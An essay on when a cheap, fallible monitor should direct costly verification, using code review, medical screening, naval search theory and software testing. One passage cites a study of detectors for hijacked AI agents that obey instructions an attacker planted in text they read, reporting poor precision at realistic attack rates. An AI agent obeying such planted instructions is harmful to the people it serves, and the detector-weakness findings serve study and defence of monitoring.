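# When fallible monitors should direct costly verification, and when undirected checking does as well

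## Monitors, warnings and the cost of checking

In directed checking, reviewers do costly examinations first on the items that a cheap, fallible monitor has flagged as suspect. In undirected checking, they choose items without using the flags, for instance at random. The choice arises wherever there are too many items to examine them all, as in code review, cancer screening, fact-checking and the inspection of benefit claims. Suppose a software team has 10,000 code changes and enough staff time to review 500. An AI monitor has gone through all 10,000 and flagged some as suspect, but most of those flags will be wrong. The team can send its reviewers to the flagged changes, or it can pick 500 changes without looking at the flags.

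Software companies now face this choice because AI tools produce changes faster than people can read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests (proposed code changes) grew 3.1-fold over their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The company was unusually AI-friendly, so the shift may well be smaller elsewhere.

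### The terms, on one example

A fault is whatever the team is looking for, in this case a bug. A check, in this case a review, is the costly examination that determines, more or less reliably, whether an item has a fault. A warning is the monitor's mark on one item, and a flagged item is one with a warning.

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 changes are faulty. The base rate, the share of all items that are faulty, is 1%. The monitor flags 60 of the 100 faulty changes, so its sensitivity (also called recall) is 60%. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 sound changes, a false-positive rate of 5%.

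| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 495 | 555 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,405 | 9,445 |
| All changes | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are faulty, here 60 out of 555, or 10.8%. Lift is precision divided by the base rate, which is 1% here, so the lift is also 10.8. A hundred flagged changes contain about eleven faults on average, compared with one in a hundred changes drawn at random.

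The budget is the total money, time or computation available for monitoring and checking. If we ignore for now what the monitor itself uses, the team's budget is 500 reviews, which is fewer than the 555 flags. A team that reviewed only flagged changes would still leave some of them unread, and it would miss the 40 faulty changes that the monitor did not flag.

Long changes take more effort to review than short ones, but a budget counted in reviews treats them as about equal. Researchers who predict which changes will introduce bugs therefore often count lines instead. For instance, *Refactoring ≠ Bug-Inducing* (2025) scores prediction methods by how many buggy lines a team would find by inspecting 20% of all lines of code. A monitor that mostly flags long changes can look good when the budget is 500 changes and much worse when it is a fixed number of lines.

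### Why most warnings about a rare fault are false

The monitor in the example is fairly good. It flags a faulty change twelve times as often as it flags a sound one (60% against 5%). Yet 495 of its 555 warnings are false, because sound changes outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1, and a small percentage of a very large group is still a lot of changes. With b for the base rate, s for the sensitivity and f for the false-positive rate, Bayes' rule gives

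precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f).

The same rule is easier to follow in odds. Before any warning, the odds that a change is faulty are 1 to 99. A warning multiplies those odds by s/f, which is 12, so the odds for a flagged change are 12 to 99, or about 1 to 8.

Better sensitivity would not help much. If the monitor caught all 100 faulty changes and kept its 5% false-positive rate, precision would rise only to 16.8%. At its present sensitivity, half of its warnings would be right only if it flagged no more than 60 sound changes, a false-positive rate of about 0.6%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argues that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is also the limiting factor for systems that watch computer networks for break-ins.

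The next table keeps the monitor at 60% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, and varies only how common faults are among the 10,000 changes.

| Base rate | Faulty changes flagged | Sound changes flagged | Precision | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6 | about 500 | 1.2% | 11.9 |
| 1% | 60 | 495 | 10.8% | 10.8 |
| 10% | 600 | 450 | 57.1% | 5.7 |
| 50% | 3,000 | 250 | 92.3% | 1.8 |

As faults become rarer, precision falls and lift rises. When half of all changes are faulty, nearly all warnings are correct, but a flagged change is less than twice as likely to be faulty as one picked at random. When faults are very rare, almost every warning is false, but lift approaches its maximum of s/f, or 12.

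People find this hard to see when the figures are given as percentages. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* describes an experiment in which Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 24 experienced physicians how likely colon cancer is after a positive test for hidden blood in the stool. All were given a base rate of 0.3%, a sensitivity of 50% and a false-positive rate of 3%. Their answers ranged from 1% to 99%; the right answer is about 5%. When another 24 physicians got the same facts as counts of people, 16 of them got it right. About 19 in 20 positive results on that test are wrong, but people who test positive are still about 16 times as likely as average to have the disease. With the mammography figures in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* (1% base rate, 90% sensitivity, 9% false positives), about 9% of women with a positive mammogram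 have cancer, which is close to the result in the code example.

Published scores for AI monitors tend to hide the effect of rare faults on precision, because test sets contain far more faults than real traffic does. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors for misbehaving AI agents, such as agents that obey instructions an attacker planted in text they read. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. Abbasi and colleagues then tested their own detectors at a more plausible attack rate of 2%. One had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that it scored a random attack above a random harmless run 88% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. Its precision was 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one, a lift of 3.8 over the 2% attack rate. Precision ranged from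 3.9% to 11.7% as they changed the proportion of harmless runs that closely resembled attacks.

A change in the base rate can even change which of two monitors is better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images are synthetic, an ensemble of several detectors has a precision of 12.8% and a single detector has 56.5%, because the ensemble's false-positive rate is 9.4 times as high. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, avoid this problem by not comparing monitors on precision. They cap the share of harmless runs that a monitor may flag, to represent limited review capacity, and measure how much misuse it catches under that cap.

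### Whether to check, and where to check first

The team's choice involves two questions. The first is whether a given change is worth reviewing at all, and the second is which changes should get the 500 reviews the team will do in any case. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) make this distinction for classifiers in general in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. When each decision is independent, one acts on an item if its probability of being faulty exceeds a threshold determined by the costs, so the probability has to be about right. With a fixed quota, only the ranking of items by that probability matters.

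Whether a 10.8% chance of a bug justifies an hour of a reviewer's time depends on the harm the bug would do. Once the team has committed to 500 reviews, it will use the hour either way, and the remaining question is whether to review a flagged change or some other one. The fact that nearly nine in ten warnings are false helps the team judge whether a review is worthwhile, but it doesn't settle which changes to review, because more than 99 in 100 of the unflagged changes are sound too. A high lift doesn't show that reviews are worthwhile, since ten times a negligible chance may still be negligible. If the team can stop early and spend the money on something else, it has to consider both questions together.

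The review budget affects how one should judge a monitor. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) had language models solve mathematics problems and assess their own answers. They compared two scores for finding the wrong answers. One was the model's stated verdict, taken as a probability, and the other came from a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. With a fixed number of answers to review, rescaling a score without changing the order doesn't change which answers are selected, so a monitor that doubles every probability directs checks just as well. They also prove that, at a given base rate, AUROC depends only on the share of errors caught averaged over every possible budget, so a budget of 80% counts as much as one of 5%. In one of their experiments, AUROC did not establish a difference between the two scores, but at a 5% budget the probe caught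 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (2026) makes a similar point, that a classifier with good overall accuracy may rank poorly the items that matter when capacity is short.

Gulati and Wunder also used the scores to select questions for extra computation. Where extra computation helps on average, it also helps on randomly selected questions, so they credit a score only with the improvement beyond what random selection achieves with the same amount of computation. A monitor that directs reviews should likewise be compared with the same amount of random reviewing.

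### What a check costs and what it misses

A person or a machine can carry out a check, and the same tool can be a monitor in one place and a check in another. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI review agents on 1,000 open-source pull requests, each with a bug that developers had confirmed. The best agent cost $2.97 per pull request. At that price, reviewing all 10,000 changes would cost about $30,000. One firm would consider that cheap monitoring, while for another it would be the whole budget for checks.

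Neither human reviewers nor agents find every bug. The best agent named the known bug among its first five comments in 71.9% of cases. Human reviewers had caught 50%, but that figure reflects how Yang and colleagues built the benchmark, taking half the bugs from review discussions and half from fixes made after the change was merged. Together, people and the agent caught 82.1%. The benchmark measures only whether known bugs are found, so it gives no false-alarm rate. If a check misses the same proportion of faults wherever the team uses it, the misses reduce the yield of directed and undirected checking by the same proportion, and the comparison between them doesn't change. Misses matter more when a warning changes how well the reviewer checks.

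A warning can also change how long a check takes. The reviewer of a flagged change has to read it and also confirm or rule out the warning, and ruling out a vague warning can take longer than approving a change that looks clean. If flagged changes took twice as long to review, the team's budget would cover only 250 of them. Yang and colleagues cite an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many automated comments, yet pull requests took longer on average to close.

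A warning can make checking faster and more successful when it tells the reviewer where to look. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated reviews of claims for food assistance in the United States. He assumed, rather than measured, that settling one AI flag takes 5 minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while searching one category of a case, such as earned income, without a flag takes 10 minutes and succeeds half the time. The simulation also includes errors that the AI tool can never flag, such as income from a job the applicant did not disclose, because nothing in the case file points to them.

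### Four views

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is costly when intruders are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detection system useless. People who manage checking budgets have responded to this problem in four ways.

Some would check flagged items first, even when most flags are false. Their only condition is that a flagged item is more likely to be faulty than a random one, by enough to justify any extra resources needed to check it.

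Others would ignore the warnings and choose items to check at random, or by a rule that spreads checks evenly. They would spend the monitor's budget on more checks instead, and they doubt that directing a check is as cheap as it looks.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, favor reporting only the warnings that are likely to be right. They accept that the code reviewer they trained at OpenAI misses somewhat more bugs as a result, because they worry that developers will bypass a tool altogether if it raises too many false alarms.

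Auditors can also split the budget, using some checks where the monitor warns and the rest on items chosen at random, regardless of the monitor's output. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal for testing whether an organisation still understands its own research, would let auditors select work using automated risk signals, at random, or through a combination of the two.

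## The case for following warnings that are mostly false

In the code example, 495 of the 555 warnings are false. The argument for following them anyway is that reviewers would waste more time checking changes at random. If a review always finds a bug that is there, about 54 of 500 reviews of flagged changes find a bug, compared with 5 of 500 reviews of randomly chosen changes. The team therefore spends about 446 reviews finding nothing when it follows the warnings, and 495 when it picks at random.

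So a warning doesn't have to be probably right. It only has to be right more often than a random pick.

The bugs that the monitor misses hardly affect the comparison with random review. On average, 500 random reviews find 2 of the 40 unflagged bugs and 3 of the 60 flagged ones. A team that follows the warnings instead misses those 2 but finds 51 more of the flagged bugs.

### How much likelier a flagged item is to be faulty

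Lift measures this advantage. Dividing the earlier formula for precision by the base rate b gives

lift = s / (s × b + f × (1 − b)),

where s is again the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. The bottom of the fraction is the share of all items that the monitor flags. In the example the monitor flags 60% of the faulty changes but only 5.55% of all changes, and 60 divided by 5.55 is 10.8.

When faults are rare, lift is close to s/f, so it depends almost entirely on the ratio of the two rates. A monitor that flags 6% of faulty changes and 0.5% of sound ones has the same lift as the one in the example, but it flags only about 56 in 10,000 changes, so the team would soon run out of flagged changes to check.

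Lift is above 1 whenever s is larger than f, whatever the base rate. The denominator is a weighted average of s and f, so it is smaller than s whenever f is. Following any monitor that flags faulty items more often than sound ones therefore beats picking at random, even if 99 in 100 of its warnings are false. If it flags both equally often, following it gains nothing. Fuzzing tests a program by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs, and *SoK* (Weissberg, Möller and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that a fuzzer directed at code without bugs is unlikely to do better than an undirected one.

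Precision can't exceed 100%, so lift can't exceed 1/b. A perfect monitor has a lift of 100 if 1% of changes are faulty, but only 3.3 if 30% are.

### How much more a directed check may cost

The comparison of 54 bugs with 5 assumes that every review costs the same and works equally well. To drop that assumption, compare what a dollar buys. A dollar spent on directed checks finds, on average, precision × (chance that a directed check detects a fault that is there) / (cost of a directed check). For undirected checks, the base rate takes the place of precision, and the cost and the detection chance are those of an undirected check. Directed checking finds more faults per dollar when

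lift > (cost of a directed check / cost of an undirected check) × (detection chance of an undirected check / detection chance of a directed check).

Suppose that a flagged change takes twice as long to review, and that reviewers, tired of false alarms, catch only 50% of the bugs in flagged changes instead of 70%. The lift must then exceed 2 × 0.7/0.5, or 2.8. A lift of 10.8 is still well above that. The attack detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested, with a lift of 3.8, would also pass.

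The right-hand side can also be less than 1. With the times and success rates that Chohlas-Wood assumed for food-assistance reviews, the break-even lift is about 0.31. The warning makes the check so much quicker and more successful that following it would be worthwhile even if flagged categories contained somewhat fewer errors than average.

The condition must also account for the monitor's cost. If the budget is B and the monitor costs M, a team with the monitor can spend only B − M on directed checks, while a team without it can spend all of B on undirected ones. The left-hand side of the condition becomes lift × (1 − M/B). In the code example, 46 directed reviews find about as many bugs as 500 random ones, so if all reviews cost the same, the monitor could use up to about 91% of the budget before the team would do better without it.

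A monitor that reads everything can use up that much. At $2.97 per change, the price of Yang and colleagues' best agent, reading all 10,000 changes costs $29,700. If a human review costs $60, the team's entire budget is $30,000, and after paying for the monitor it can afford 5 reviews. It would do much better to run the monitor on only half of the changes. That costs $14,850, produces about 278 flags and leaves enough money to review 252 of them, which would find about 27 bugs. Random reviews costing the full $30,000 would find 5. (The price is real, but the accuracy is that of the invented monitor in the example.)

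The monitor costs $2.97 per change and flags 5.55% of the changes it reads, so each flag costs about $54. A directed review therefore costs $114 in total, 1.9 times the $60 cost of a random one. Running the monitor on more changes than the reviewers can follow up only adds to the cost.

The table compares three cases: the code example, a weak monitor, and a team whose changes are often faulty. It leaves out the cost of the monitor and assumes that all reviews cost the same and find every bug.

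| | Code example | Weak monitor | Common faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1% | 1% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 8% | 5% |
| Lift | 10.8 | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| Highest possible lift | 100 | 100 | 3.3 |
| Bugs found in 500 directed reviews | 54 | 6 | 419 |
| Bugs found in 500 random reviews | 5 | 5 | 150 |

The weak monitor carries some information, but a small increase in review time cancels the benefit. If a flagged change takes 25% longer to review, the team can do only 400 directed reviews, which find 5 bugs, the same number as 500 random reviews. The team then loses whatever it paid for the monitor.

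When 30% of changes are faulty, 84% of the monitor's warnings are correct, compared with 10.8% in the code example. Yet directed reviews can take less extra time here before random reviews find more bugs. If directed reviews took three times as long as random ones, the team could do 167 of them and would find about 140 bugs, fewer than the 150 from random reviews. If they took more than 3.3 times as long, they would find fewer bugs than random reviews even if every warning were correct. When both kinds of review take equally long, though, directed reviews find 269 more bugs than random ones here and only 49 more in the code example. A team deciding how much to pay for a monitor therefore needs to know the absolute gain as well as the lift, which measures the relative gain.

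### When the flags run out

All of this applies only while flagged items remain unchecked. Once the team in the code example has reviewed all 555 flagged changes, it has to turn to the unflagged ones, of which 0.42% are faulty, less than half the base rate.

| Reviews | Bugs found, flagged changes first | Bugs found, random order | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| 555 | 60 | 6 | 54 |
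| 1,000 | 62 | 10 | 52 |
| 2,000 | 66 | 20 | 46 |
| 5,000 | 79 | 50 | 29 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The team's lead over the random reviewer grows until the 555th review and then shrinks, because the team has already reviewed the changes most likely to contain bugs, while the random reviewer still finds one bug per hundred changes. A manager who doubles the review budget from 500 to 1,000 will find only 8 more bugs by following the flags. The warnings are still worth following, since the team that used them is 52 bugs ahead at 1,000 reviews, but the extra money might be better spent on a monitor that catches more bugs.

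When the team can review everything, the order affects only how soon it finds the bugs. If it starts with the flagged changes, it finds the average bug after about 2,280 reviews, compared with about 5,000 in random order. Finding bugs sooner prevents more harm if the code is already running than if the release is waiting for the last review.

A monitor that scores each item can keep guiding the choice of what to check after one that only flags items no longer can. Weissberg and colleagues note that a tool that only marks locations as relevant or irrelevant treats all the marked ones alike, while a score can rank them. The lift of a set of flags is an average. With a good score, items at the top of the list have a higher lift than that average and items near the bottom have a lower one, so direction may be worth the extra resources for the first hundred checks but not for the next hundred.

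### The rule from search theory

Naval analysts developed the general theory of this problem during the Second World War, when the US Navy had a limited number of ships and aircraft to search for submarines. Bernard Koopman wrote up their results in 1946. Koopman (1957) completed a series of three journal papers on the subject while the original report was still confidential. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, states the basic problem as dividing a given amount of search effort to maximize the chance of finding an object in a given space.

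Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, derives Koopman's simplest case, in which an object lies in one of two regions and the searcher knows the probability of each. A ship that moves at random through a region sometimes crosses water it has already covered, so more searching brings diminishing returns. If the ship sweeps a strip of width W along a track of length L in a region of area A, it finds an object located there with probability 1 − e^(−WL/A).

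Suppose the two regions are equally large and the object has an 80% chance of being in the first. The searcher should start by putting all the effort there. After a sweep of about 1.4 times the region's area, the chance of missing an object that is there falls to one in four. A quarter of 80% is 20%, which matches the second region's 20%, so the two regions are now equally likely to hold the object and the searcher should divide any further effort equally between them. If the budget is too small to reach that point, the searcher should never enter the second region.

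According to Engler, Koopman also noticed that a searcher who fails, then gets more ship time and plans the rest of the search optimally, spends the same total effort in each region as one who knew the full budget from the start. A team can therefore start such a plan without knowing how long its money will last.

A version in which the searcher looks in one box at a time is closer to code review. Each box has a probability p of holding the object, a cost c per look, and a chance q that a look finds the object if it is there. To minimize the expected cost of finding the object, the searcher should look next in the box with the highest p × q / c, which is the chance of success per unit of cost. If the look fails, the searcher revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule and compares the boxes again. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, credits the result to the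 statistician David Blackwell, whose solution Matula reported in 1964, and independently to Black. If looks never miss, the rule reduces to p/c, which Richard Bellman had published in 1957.

For a related problem, *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* (Ross, 1968) uses a proof that swaps two neighboring looks. Suppose the searcher looks in box 1 and then in box 2. The second look happens only if the first one fails, so the two looks cost c₁ + (1 − p₁q₁)c₂ on average. In the opposite order they cost c₂ + (1 − p₂q₂)c₁. What happens afterwards is the same in either order. The first order costs less exactly when p₁q₁/c₁ is larger than p₂q₂/c₂, so swapping the two looks lowers the average cost of any plan that breaks the rule.

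Black (1965), in *Discrete Sequential Search*, proves the rule with a drawing. He plots the chance of having found the object against the money spent, so the expected cost is the area above the curve. Sensible plans differ only in the order of their steps, and the area is smallest when the steepest steps come first. He compares the rule to shopping where one expects to get the most for a dollar.

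The break-even condition for directed checking applies the same comparison to two groups, the flagged items and a random sample. The search rule also allows each item to have its own probability and review time. Suppose one change has a 50% chance of a bug and takes ten minutes to review, another has a 20% chance and takes two minutes, and reviewers catch 80% of bugs in both. The chance of finding a bug is 4% per minute for the first change and 8% for the second, so the reviewer should start with the second, even though it is less likely to be faulty. If that review finds nothing, the chance of finding a bug by reviewing the second change again drops to about 1.9% per minute, and the reviewer should go on to the first.

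### What the rule assumes

A searcher who finds the object stops, whereas a software team goes on to look for other bugs. This difference mostly doesn't matter. If all reviews cost the same and each change gets at most one, the expected number of bugs found is the sum of each review's chance of finding one, so the team maximizes it by reviewing the changes with the highest chances first. For the single object, Ross reports that Chew and Kadane showed that, when all looks cost the same, the rule also gives the best chance of success within any fixed budget.

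When reviews take different amounts of time and the total time is fixed, the rule can select the wrong ones. Suppose a reviewer has ten hours. One change takes six hours to review and has a 30% chance of containing a bug, and two others take five hours each and have a 20% chance each. The rule puts the six-hour change first, which leaves too little time for either of the others. Reviewing those two instead would find 0.4 bugs on average rather than 0.3. The problem hardly matters when there are hundreds of small reviews.

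The rule also treats all finds as equally valuable. Ross gives a counterexample in which an object is three times as likely to be in the first of two boxes. A look in either box costs 10, and finding the object is worth 210 in the second box and nothing in the first. Under the rule, the searcher opens the first box first, but starting with the second does better on average. A team that cares more about security holes than spelling mistakes therefore has to consider the harm a bug would do as well as the chance of finding one. Ross also shows that when all finds are worth the same, the best plan at any point is either to follow the rule or to stop, so the value of a find determines when to stop but doesn't change the search order.

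The rule also assumes that repeated reviews are independent, which is more doubtful when the reviewers are human. Suppose each review catches half of the bugs present. A flagged change that has passed one review still has a 5.7% chance of being faulty, compared with 0.42% for an unflagged change that nobody has read. Under the rule, the team would review every flagged change five times before opening the first unflagged one. That would make sense if the reviews were independent, but a second reviewer may well overlook the same subtle bug for the same reason as the first, which would make later reviews much less useful than the formula implies.

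Under Lawrence Stone's 1975 theorem, as Hong (2023) presents it in *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan*, the searcher always puts the next bit of effort where its rate of return is highest, and that rate falls gradually until the budget is gone. Stone also assumes diminishing returns, so that each additional hour in the same place adds less than the one before. A reviewer who needs an hour to understand a module before seeing anything wrong with it doesn't fit this assumption, and will do badly by moving on after ten minutes.

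Above all, the searcher has to know the probabilities. Hong stresses that the optimal plan maximizes the chance of detection according to the analyst's own beliefs about where the object is, and that a plan based on different beliefs might have a better chance in reality. In the two-region example, if the object is in the first region, an analyst who gave that region 90% would find it sooner than one who gave it 80%. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) shows that the real chance of detection under the optimal plan approaches certainty as search time grows without limit, so enough searching eventually makes up for a poor starting point, but a team that can do only 500 reviews out of 10,000 can't rely on that.

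How accurate the probabilities have to be depends on the lift. If a team estimates a lift of 10.8 and the break-even point is 2, following the warnings would still be worthwhile if the true lift were a fifth of the estimate. If the estimated lift is 1.25 and the break-even point is 1.1, overestimating the lift by 15% is enough to make following the warnings look worthwhile when it isn't. Errors in the probabilities also affect the order of first checks less than the number of repeat checks. The order stays the same unless an error changes the ranking, but a team that overestimates how well its reviews work will stop rechecking changes too early.

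The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, went wrong in this way. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe how they mapped the likely position of the wreck for the French accident investigators after two years without success. They started from probabilities based on the last known position, earlier accidents and the drift of bodies, then revised them for four failed searches. In one, ships had listened for the flight recorders' beacons. The team estimated a 77% chance of detecting the beacons where the ships had passed close enough, allowing for the possibility that the crash had destroyed them. The failure therefore cut the weight of each place the ships had covered to 23% of its previous value, relative to places they hadn't.

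The wreck was in one of the covered areas. Investigators later tested a recovered beacon, and it gave no signal even with a full battery. Stone and colleagues had doubts about the beacons, so they had also drawn a second map that assumed both had failed. The wreck lay in a high-probability area of that map. The 2011 search began near the center of the probability map and found the wreck within a week. Stone and colleagues think that failing to plan the 2010 search in the same way delayed the discovery by up to a year, though they are judging their own method.

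Some evidence goes beyond single successes. In *Search Theory* (2017), a profile published by INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, Stone recalls that the US Navy for a time planned some submarine searches by hand and others with his group's program. The chance of detection was about twice as high with the program. The profile doesn't explain how searches were assigned to each method, so the easier ones may have gone to the program. According to the profile, Koopman objected to using subjective probabilities, while Stone thought the theory was hard to apply without them. A team with a code monitor is in a better position than either of them, because it handles thousands of changes, rather than a single plane crash, and can count how often the monitor's flags are right.

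Finally, the basic rule assumes that the object doesn't react to the search. A bug stays where it is whatever the team reviews, but someone who cheats on a benefit claim may learn what triggers a warning and avoid it. Lidbetter reviews games in which a hider chooses the box to make the search as long as possible. If all the boxes take the same time to search and looks are equally likely to succeed, the hider's best strategy is to choose one at random, and the searcher then has no reason to open any box before the others.

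## The case for checking without direction

Software researchers compared directed and undirected checking decades before AI tools wrote code. A program that reads two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, so testers can try only a tiny share. They can draw inputs at random, or they can analyze the program first and choose inputs methodically. Böhme and Paul (2015) write in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* that the field had struggled for thirty years to understand why the two approaches seem almost equally good.

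### Dividing the inputs into classes

In partition testing, the tester divides all of a program's possible inputs into classes whose members should behave alike, then tests at least one input from each class. A class might contain the inputs for one feature in the program's specification, or the inputs that take the same path through the code.

In 1984, Duran and Ntafos compared partition testing with random testing in simulations, and the two methods found very similar numbers of errors. Hamlet and Taylor repeated the experiments in 1990 with different parameters, and partition testing did slightly better every time. Böhme and Paul report that Weyuker and Jeng showed in 1991 that the result of the comparison depends on how often inputs in each class fail.

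Suppose 100 of a program's 10,000 possible inputs fail. A tester divides the inputs into a class of 1,000 and a class of 9,000, and runs one test from each.

| Where the failing inputs are | Chance that one test per class finds a failure | Chance that two random tests find one |
|---|---|---|
| All in the small class | 10% | 2.0% |
| Spread evenly | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| All in the large class | 1.1% | 2.0% |

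The small class has a tenth of the inputs but gets half of the tests. In effect, the tester is assuming that it contains more than its share of failures. Testing it more heavily helps in the first row, makes no difference in the second and hurts in the third. Weyuker and Jeng concluded that partition testing works best when each class contains only failing inputs or only sound ones, because a single test then shows whether the whole class fails.

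Someone who divides inputs by program feature usually has no evidence about which row applies, and random testing does well in that situation. The flags in the code example also divide changes into classes, but the team can count how often flagged changes turn out to be faulty, so it knows its situation resembles the first row. Undirected checking does as well as directed checking only when the classes carry no information about where the faults are.

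A tester who has no such information can do slightly better than random testing by giving each class a number of tests proportional to its size. *PSALM* (Zhou, Poon and colleagues, 2025) cites proofs that this is never worse than random testing, however the tester defines the classes. In the example, the tester would run one test from the small class and nine from the large one. Ten random tests have a 9.6% chance of finding a failure. The proportional tests have a 10.0% chance if all the failures are in the small class and about a 9.6% chance in the other two cases. The gain is small because the average number of failing tests is 0.1 in every case, and spreading the tests out only makes it less likely that two will both fail.

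Zhou and colleagues extend the proof to metamorphic testing, in which testers who don't know the correct output check a relation between outputs, such as sin(−x) = −sin(x). In experiments on eight programs with 184 deliberately faulty versions, proportional selection generally did better than the existing methods. A software team without a useful monitor could do the same by reviewing one change in twenty from each part of its program, which requires knowing only how many changes each part has.

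### What a systematic test may cost

Böhme and Paul assume that a methodical tester can divide a program's inputs into the best possible classes, and ask how much time the analysis needed to do this can take before it stops being worthwhile. In their model, there are k classes. The inputs in a class either all reveal the same error or reveal none, but nobody knows beforehand which classes reveal errors.

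A random test takes one unit of time. The random tester draws from all inputs and may hit the same class repeatedly. A systematic test takes c units, including the analysis, and always comes from a class chosen at random from those not yet tested. A tester reaches confidence x when the tested classes contain a share x of all inputs. If x is 90% and no test has failed, the program works correctly on at least 90% of its inputs.

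After n units of time, the systematic tester has run n/c tests and covered an average share of n/(c·k) of the inputs. This share grows at a constant rate, so the tester needs x·k·c units to reach confidence x.

The random tester slows down. If all classes are the same size, the average share covered after n tests is

1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ, or roughly 1 − e^(−n/k).

A test makes progress only if it lands in a new class, which happens less often as more classes are covered. With 100 classes, the first 100 random tests cover about 63% of the classes. The next 100 cover 63% of what remains, adding 23 percentage points, and the 100 after that add 8 or 9. Each batch of 100 shrinks the untested share by the same proportion, so the rate of discovery decays exponentially.

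If a systematic test takes 2 units of time in this example, random testing leads at first. After 80 units it has covered 55% of the inputs, compared with 40% for systematic testing. Both reach 80% after 160 units, and then systematic testing leads. Setting the two times equal shows that, with equal classes, systematic testing reaches confidence x first only if c, the time per systematic test, is below −ln(1 − x)/x.

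When classes differ in size, a short calculation gives a limit that holds for any program. After n random tests, a class with a share p of the inputs is still untested with a probability of about e^(−np), so on average it adds p·e^(−np) to the untested share. That amount is largest when p = 1/n, where it equals 1/(e·n). Random tests have probably hit the larger classes by then, and the smaller ones contain too few inputs to matter. With k classes, the untested share is therefore at most k/(e·n), so k/(e·(1 − x)) random tests are always enough to bring average coverage up to x. The systematic tester needs x·k tests at c units each. Random testing is faster on average whenever

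c > 1 / (e · x · (1 − x)).

Böhme and Paul give a longer proof of this bound, for confidence levels of at least 63%. At 90% confidence the bound is about 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, random testing reaches that confidence sooner than any systematic method that takes more than about 41 milliseconds per test.

| Confidence | Break-even cost, equal classes | Upper bound, any classes |
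|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 99% | 4.65 | 37 |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 3,680 |

The bound is loose at high confidence. Böhme and Paul simulated programs with 1,000 classes and four patterns of class sizes, and averaged 1,000 runs of each experiment. At 99% confidence, the break-even ratio of time per systematic test to time per random test never exceeded 7, although the bound allows 37. A systematic method that takes ten times as long per test would have been slower than random testing in all four cases.

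Real methods probably have even less room, because nobody knows the true classes. Tests that run every branch of a program can still miss bugs, and finding inputs for the last uncovered branches takes much more work than finding the first. Random testing isn't quite as simple as in the model either. Most random strings aren't valid input for a program that reads XML files, for example, so a random tester also needs to know the input format. Böhme and Paul assume that both testers know it.

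The result depends on the systematic method taking more effort per test and having no advantage at the start. With equal classes, the first systematic test is no likelier to find a bug than the first random one. In the terms used for monitors, its lift is 1, and any effort it takes beyond one unit is wasted. It gains an advantage only as random tests begin to land in classes already tested. Once random tests have covered 80% of the classes, one in five reaches a new class, and a systematic test is more efficient if it takes less than 5 units. Böhme and Paul therefore also propose a hybrid that starts with random tests and then switches to systematic ones. The monitor in the code example, by contrast, has an advantage from the first check.

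Random testing is also less effective when the bugs are in very small classes of inputs. If a program fails only when one 32-bit number takes one particular value, a random test has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of finding the bug. In the most uneven of Böhme and Paul's simulations, most classes each contained less than a millionth of the inputs. Random testing quickly covers most of a program's inputs, but it found fewer than 3 of 20 errors in 10,000 tests. A systematic test could take up to 100 times as long as a random one, and systematic testing would still find at least as many errors in the same total time. Böhme and Paul had made small classes more likely to be faulty, which counts against random testing, but users would soon report the bugs that ordinary inputs trigger anyway.

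A random tester also can't easily tell how much is left to find. Hamlet and Taylor argued that testers who find no bug can't claim any degree of confidence that none exists, however long they test. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, responds with statistics that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen. If a long run of tests keeps revealing behavior seen only once or twice before, much of the program's behavior is probably still undiscovered. He tested some of the estimates on six open-source programs and found their errors reasonably small. The estimates measure the chance that the next test will reveal something new, so a very rare bug can remain even when that chance is close to zero.

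### Many targets at once

Arcuri and colleagues (2012) found that random testing also scales better with the number of targets, such as branches of a program, than a directed method that works on one target until it succeeds before moving to the next. Böhme and Paul, in *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, quote the 2012 paper's conclusion that random testing is "more effective and predictable than commonly thought".

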